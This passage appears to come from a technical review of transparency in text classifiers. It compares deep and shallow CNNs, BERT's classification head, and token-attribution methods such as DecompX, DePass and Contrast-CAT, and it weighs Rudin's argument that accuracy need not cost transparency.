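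The number of terms is a more immediate obstacle, since around 5,000 activations form more than 12 million pairs. Oldfield and colleagues examined the request "Provide me instructions for making a nuclear bomb" with Gemma 3. The second-order classifier gave it a score of 18.11, clearly harmful, but no pair of activations contributed more than about 0.005, or about 0.03% of the score. The researchers acknowledge that the combinations are "dense, and lack obvious legibility to humans".

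They suggest using SAE features instead of raw activations, or allowing interactions only among a few important features. Twenty SAE features would form only 190 pairs, few enough for someone to check each one. An inactive SAE feature is exactly zero, so a pair would contribute only when both features were active.

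## Depth and transparency: what extra layers buy and what they hide

Sparse, concept-based and polynomial output layers change how a classifier turns features into class scores. Most layers in a modern classifier come before the features, and adding more of them obscures how words become features rather than how features affect the scores. Layers added before the features also improve accuracy by a different amount than layers added after them.

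### Shallow and very deep text CNNs

In the mid-2010s, image classifiers improved greatly as they became deeper, and researchers tried to repeat this with text. Conneau, Schwenk and colleagues (2016), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built character-level networks with 9, 17, 29 and 49 convolutional layers. Each filter covers only three positions, but each added layer widens the stretch of text that a position depends on. In the 29-layer network with max-pooling, each final position can depend on 173 characters, or more than 30 English words.

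Across three kinds of pooling and eight data sets, going from 9 to 17 layers or from 17 to 29 lowered the error in 43 of 48 comparisons, but usually not by much. With max-pooling, the 29-layer network's error was about one percentage point lower than the 9-layer network's on both Yelp and Amazon reviews rated on a five-star scale.

On the Yelp ratings, a 49-layer network had a higher error than a 29-layer one (37.4% against 35.3%). Its training error was also higher (35.5% against 29.6%), so it did worse because it was harder to train, not because it overfitted. Shortcut connections, which add a block's input to its output, lowered the 49-layer network's error to 36.2%, which was still higher than that of the 29-layer network without shortcuts.

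*Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization* compares these results with a word-level CNN that has one convolutional layer, 500 filters and a linear output layer. The table shows error rates in percent on six of the eight data sets:

| Classifier | AG News | Yelp, two classes | Yelp, five stars | Yahoo topics | Amazon, two classes | Amazon, five stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear model | 7.64 | 4.36 | 40.14 | 28.96 | 7.98 | 44.74 |
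| Characters, 9 layers | 9.17 | 4.88 | 36.73 | 27.60 | 4.70 | 37.95 |
| Characters, 29 layers | 8.67 | 4.28 | 35.28 | 26.57 | 4.28 | 37.00 |
| Words, one layer | 6.95 | 3.44 | 34.21 | 26.06 | 4.27 | 37.51 |
| Words, one layer plus pretrained phrase embeddings | 6.57 | 2.90 | 32.39 | 24.85 | 3.79 | 36.24 |

Even without the phrase embeddings, the one-layer network had a lower error than the 29-layer network on seven of the eight data sets, although the two were practically tied on the two-class Amazon reviews. The one-layer network was also much faster, classifying the test set of five-star Yelp reviews in 6 seconds, while the nine-layer character network took 215.

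The comparison isn't rigorous, as Johnson and Zhang acknowledge. They took the deep networks' results from the earlier paper by Conneau and colleagues, who had cut or padded every text to 1,014 characters. The networks also differ in input as well as depth, since the shallow one reads words and the deep ones read characters.

Le, Cerisara and Denis (2017), in *Do Convolutional Networks need to be Deep for Text Classification?*, separated these two differences by training shallow and deep networks on both kinds of input. Their deep networks were DenseNets, in which each layer within a block receives the outputs of all the earlier layers in that block. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the best deep network for each kind of input. It also includes fastText, a linear model that averages word embeddings and has no hidden nonlinear layer:

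| Classifier | AG News | Yelp, two classes | Yelp, five stars | DBpedia | Yahoo topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, shallow | 90.7 | 94.4 | 60.3 | 98.0 | 70.2 |
| Characters, deep | 92.1 | 95.0 | 64.1 | 98.5 | 73.4 |
| Words, shallow | 92.2 | 95.9 | 64.9 | 98.7 | 73.0 |
| Words, deep | 91.7 | 95.8 | 64.5 | 98.7 | 70.4 |
| fastText | 92.5 | 95.7 | 63.9 | 98.6 | 72.3 |

Depth improved the character networks on every data set and the word networks on none. (The Yahoo result for the deep word network isn't comparable, because there was only enough memory to train it on 560,000 of the 1.4 million texts.) A likely reason is that a character network needs several layers to assemble letters into words and phrases, while a word network starts with an embedding for each word.

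A better architecture later made depth useful for word-level networks too. In *Deep Pyramid Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization*, Johnson and Zhang (2017) report that one with 15 weight layers outperformed the best earlier models on six data sets.

The deeper networks achieve these gains, but their features are harder to trace back to the text. A pooled feature in the 29-layer network has passed through a nonlinear function at every layer, so its value no longer splits exactly into slot activations.

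### What pretrained transformers add

Transformers such as BERT learn from large amounts of unlabelled text before they see any labelled examples. The shallow word CNN trails the fine-tuned RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) in Sun and colleagues' experiments by about three points on AG News, two on two-class Yelp reviews and half a point on DBpedia. We can't attribute this gap to depth alone, because the two networks also differ in pretraining and attention.

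The gap can be much larger on other tasks. *ALHD* (2025) compares detectors of AI-generated Arabic text in 540 experiments that vary the model, the amount of training data and the test set. Fine-tuned BERT-type models averaged 90.2% accuracy, traditional classifiers 80.4%, and large language models without fine-tuning 49.7%.

Pretrained models can still do well without fine-tuning if an ordinary word describes each class. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) includes a classifier that uses a pretrained encoder's scores for such words, and compares it with linear probes on the frozen encoder and with full fine-tuning. The methods used only subsets of the usual training data. The tasks were movie-review sentiment (SST-2), news topics (AG News), telling subjective from objective sentences (SUBJ), and sorting questions by type (TREC-6):

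| Method | SST-2 | AG News | SUBJ | TREC-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for class words | 92.9 | 88.0 | 80.7 | 63.6 |
| Linear probe | 69.9 | 84.1 | 90.8 | 61.3 |
| Linear probe with a prompt | 86.5 | 83.2 | 93.1 | 86.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.1 | 88.2 | 93.6 | 81.5 |

Using a prompt raised the linear probe's score by 17 points on SST-2 and 25 on TREC-6, with the readout still linear. On those two tasks, the probe did at least as well as full fine-tuning, though the TREC-6 results varied a lot between runs. A linear layer can therefore be enough if the features already have a suitable form. The prompt didn't help on AG News, where the probe stayed five points behind fine-tuning.

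### A linear layer on a mixed vector

Suppose a transformer with a linear output layer classifies a review, and the 412th number in its final vector contributes +1.3 to the score for the positive class. This contribution is exact, but we can learn almost nothing about the text from it, because after the 12 layers of the smaller BERT model, any of the vector's 768 numbers can depend on every word in the review.

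In a one-layer text CNN, we can trace a feature's contribution to the score back to an n-gram and its words, but we can't do this from a transformer's output layer alone.

The standard BERT classifier isn't quite linear in this vector either. Researchers often describe its output layer as a linear layer on the special token at the start of the text, as in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026). In fact, there are two layers:

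$$\mathbf{h} = \tanh(W_{\text{pool}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{pool}}), \qquad \mathbf{s} = W_{\text{cls}}\,\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{cls}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the special token's final vector. The first layer, called the pooler, has one unit for each number in $\mathbf{x}$. Its activation function, tanh, is nearly linear around zero and levels off at −1 and 1.

RoBERTa's standard classification head has the same form, but both of its layers start fine-tuning with random weights. BERT's pooler is trained during pretraining, on the task of predicting whether one passage follows another. RoBERTa's pretraining leaves out that task, so its head has no pretrained layer.

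Whether BERT's output layer is linear therefore depends on which numbers we call the features. The tanh units in $\mathbf{h}$ have exact contributions, but the numbers in $\mathbf{x}$ don't, because they interact in the pooler. For example, if two numbers each add 1 to a unit's input, one alone gives an output of 0.76 and both give 0.96. By the earlier formula, their interaction is 0.96 − 0.76 − 0.76 + 0 = −0.56.

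### Following each token through the network

To connect the score to the words, we can split every vector in the network into parts that belong to individual tokens. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, do this from the embeddings to the class scores:

1. Write the vector of each token *i* as a sum of parts, one for each token *k* in the text: $\mathbf{x}_i = \sum_k \mathbf{x}_{i \leftarrow k}$. At the start, each token's vector has only one nonzero part, its own.
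2. In an attention layer, keep the attention weights at their values for this text. The rest of the layer is linear, so it can process each part separately.
3. Layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Subtract each part's own mean, but divide every part by the standard deviation of the whole vector.
4. For a hidden unit with input *x* and a nonlinear function *f*, replace *f* with a straight line through zero whose slope is $f(x)/x$. Use this slope for every part.
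5. Divide each bias vector $\mathbf{b}$ among the parts. If $\mathbf{z}_k$ is the part of token *k* before the bias is added, its share is

$$\omega_k = \frac{|\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{z}_k|}{\sum_m |\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{z}_m|}$$

6. Pass the parts of the special token's final vector through both layers of the classification head in the same way. Each token ends up with one number per class, and these numbers add up to the class score.

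We apply the rules for nonlinear functions and biases to the two-filter classifier, $s = p_g - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p_g + p_n - 2)$. For the "not good" review, the hidden unit receives 2 from "good", 1 from "not" and −2 from the bias. Its input and output are both 1, so the slope is 1. Multiplying the bias by the contributions from "good" and "not" gives 4 and 2 in absolute value, so we assign two thirds of the bias to "good" and one third to "not".

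This leaves "good" with 2/3 of the unit's output and "not" with 1/3. Multiplying these by the output weight of −3 gives −2 and −1. "Good" also contributes +2 directly, so the totals are 0 for "good" and −1 for "not", the same as integrated gradients. If the bias is not divided between the two words, the totals are −4 for "good" and −3 for "not", the same as gradient times input.

Modarressi and colleagues say their method gives the exact effect of each token on each class. The sum of these effects is exact, but each token's share depends on the rules used to divide it, as with other attribution methods.

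Holding the attention weights fixed can also hide a token's influence. Suppose a score is a weighted average of token values, with 2 for "good" and 0 for "not". When "good" appears alone, it gets all the attention and the score is 2. Adding "not" reduces the attention weight on "good" to a quarter, which lowers the score to 0.5. The decomposition assigns +0.5 to "good" and 0 to "not", even though adding "not" lowered the score by 1.5.

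### Results for DecompX

Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX on fine-tuned BERT classifiers by masking the most important tokens first. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over different amounts of masking, so lower numbers are better. Besides sentiment and hate speech, the tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and whether a passage answers a question (QNLI). ALTI is an earlier method that combines measures of how tokens mix in each layer:

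| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 40.8 | 32.6 | 57.5 | 38.7 |
| ALTI | 57.7 | 45.9 | 63.9 | 43.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 64.5 | 40.8 | 61.1 | 45.2 |
| Gradient times input | 66.7 | 44.2 | 62.9 | 46.3 |

DecompX also did best in the opposite test, in which Modarressi and colleagues kept only the 10% of tokens that each method ranked highest. Accuracy fell from 92.9% by 2.6 points with DecompX, 7.3 points with the best competing vector-based method, and 15.6 points with the best gradient-based method.

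However, DecompX had an advantage because it distinguishes tokens that support a class from tokens that oppose it. ALTI measures only the size of a token's effect, and Modarressi and colleagues reduced the gradient methods' results to vector lengths, which are never negative. These methods may therefore mask opposing tokens early, which can make the network more confident in its prediction. Sensitivity analysis had the same disadvantage compared with LRP in the test on newsgroup posts.

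The same problem affects their test of which parts of DecompX matter. Leaving out the classification head reduced faithfulness more than leaving out the biases or the feed-forward layers. But without the head, they again had to use vector lengths, which have no sign, and losing the sign may explain part of the drop.

### Two methods from 2025

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, apply a similar decomposition to language models that generate text. They also keep the attention weights fixed, but they divide each hidden unit's output in a different way. If $a_k$ is the amount that part *k* adds to the unit's input, its share of the output is

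$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_m e^{a_m}}$$

The shares add up to 1, so the contributions are complete. But a part that adds nothing to the unit's input still gets a share, because $e^0 = 1$. If one token in a 100-token text adds 2 to a unit's input and the others add 0, that token gets only 7% of the unit's output, and the other 99 share the rest.

DePass can also trace a linear probe's score back to tokens, which isn't possible from the probe's weights alone. Hong and colleagues trained a probe to detect untruthful activations and gave language models questions along with false information. The smallest Llama 2 model then answered 10.2% of the questions in one data set correctly. Masking the tokens that DePass identified as misleading raised this to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for an earlier method that applies a probe to each token's activations. DePass outperformed the earlier method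 in 10 of 12 combinations of model and data set.

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) compared DePass with their own method by measuring how much the probability of the correct answer depended on the tokens each method ranked highest. On IMDb movie reviews, DePass did worse than random choice, scoring −15.8 against 1.5, while their own method scored 30.2. DePass did much better than random choice on factual questions, where a few tokens usually determine the answer.

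Jantsch and colleagues attribute the general difficulty of IMDb to evidence being spread over many words. Their method also tracks how tokens affect the attention weights, which DePass does not. The exponential shares may be another reason for DePass's poor result, since each unit's output is split among more tokens in long reviews.

*Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) uses gradients instead of a decomposition. For each token and layer, it subtracts baseline activations, taken from a reference text that the classifier rates as very unlikely to belong to the class. It then multiplies the difference by the gradient, weights it by attention and adds up the results over all layers. References from other classes worked better than random ones, and references from the same class worked worst.

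On four sentiment data sets with BERT, removing the tokens that Contrast-CAT ranked highest lowered the predicted probability 1.3 times as much, on average, as removing those ranked highest by the best competing method. But Contrast-CAT uses many reference texts to create explanations, then discards the explanations that do badly in a deletion test. The evaluation also uses deletion, so it favours Contrast-CAT, much as DeepFaith's evaluation favoured DeepFaith.

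### Does accuracy have to cost transparency?

Many researchers assume that a more accurate classifier must be harder to understand. The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that accurate prediction generally requires complex models. For example, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, usually predicts better than a single tree but is harder for people to read.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejected this assumption in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. She argued that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data are carefully prepared and consist of meaningful features. In one of her examples, a few rules about age and criminal record predicted whether people would commit another crime about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system used in American courts.

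Rudin gave two reasons to expect this more generally. If many models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. A readable model also helps people find errors in the data, so the next version can be more accurate. She objected to explaining opaque models afterwards, because a fully faithful explanation would have to be equivalent to the model itself. The FICO network is a good example of this problem, because it has almost as many linear formulas as training cases.

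The same network also supports her claim about accuracy, since a single linear model did as well as all those formulas. But credit data come as a table whose columns already have meanings, while with text someone has to choose or learn the features first.

For text, the measured loss in accuracy from using a transparent model depends on how good that model is. The best linear model in Johnson and Zhang's comparison got 59.9% of the five-star Yelp ratings right, and the one-layer CNN got 65.8%. In Le and colleagues' table, fastText, which is also linear, reached 63.9%, one point less than their shallow CNN. Comparing the CNN only with the weaker linear model would therefore overestimate the value of its nonlinear layer.

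In other results, the more transparent models were clearly less accurate. Traditional classifiers were ten points less accurate than fine-tuned transformers at detecting AI-generated Arabic text. Singh and colleagues' additive model was also several points behind fine-tuned BERT, even though its n-gram embeddings came from BERT. Better features might narrow these gaps, but nobody has shown that they would close them.

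The evidence is much more favourable if only the decision layers have to be transparent. On Yelp reviews, a linear output layer matched one with hidden units, and concept bottlenecks stayed within about half a point of an unrestricted classifier. But these results support a weaker claim than Rudin's, because BERT's features remain hard to read and leakage can affect named concepts.

Much of the evidence also comes from tabular data or sentiment tasks, which may be unusually easy. It is less informative about tasks such as MNLI, where the answer depends on how the words in two sentences relate.

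### Where nonlinear decision layers have helped

Hidden layers help most clearly when combinations of features determine the class. They added about ten points of accuracy on the artificial data set of Li, Fung and Abusitta, but that result doesn't show how often text classifiers need them.

The best example of extra layers helping on real language is Hewitt and Liang's task of finding grammatical dependencies, where hidden layers improved a probe's accuracy by about five points. But this task involves pairs of words in a sentence rather than whole texts, and some of the gain could come from memorisation. In detecting harmful prompts, polynomial layers improved on linear probes by at most about one point on the test data.

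Le and colleagues' deep networks provide a less direct comparison. One version of each network averaged the feature maps over the whole text and went straight to the output layer. The other used local max-pooling and two fully connected layers. For their deepest networks, the second version changed accuracy as follows, in percentage points:

| Input | AG News | Yelp, two classes | Yelp, five stars | DBpedia | Yahoo topics |
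|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | +1.5 | +0.1 | +2.0 | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| Words | −2.6 | −0.5 | −1.4 | −1.3 | −1.8 |

The extra layers may have helped the character networks, but the pooling changed at the same time. Local pooling keeps some information about where a pattern occurred, which could explain the gain without any interactions between features.

Conneau and colleagues used three fully connected layers in all their networks and didn't compare them with a linear output layer. Their results show the value of more convolutional layers, but not whether the hidden layers after the features were necessary. Finding out would require training the same network with each kind of output layer and the same pooling.

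Hidden decision layers are most likely to help when the feature extraction is frozen, as it is for a probe. If the whole network trains together, its earlier layers can learn combinations of features instead. Each feature's contribution to the score then stays easy to read, but the interactions happen in the layers that compute the features from the words.
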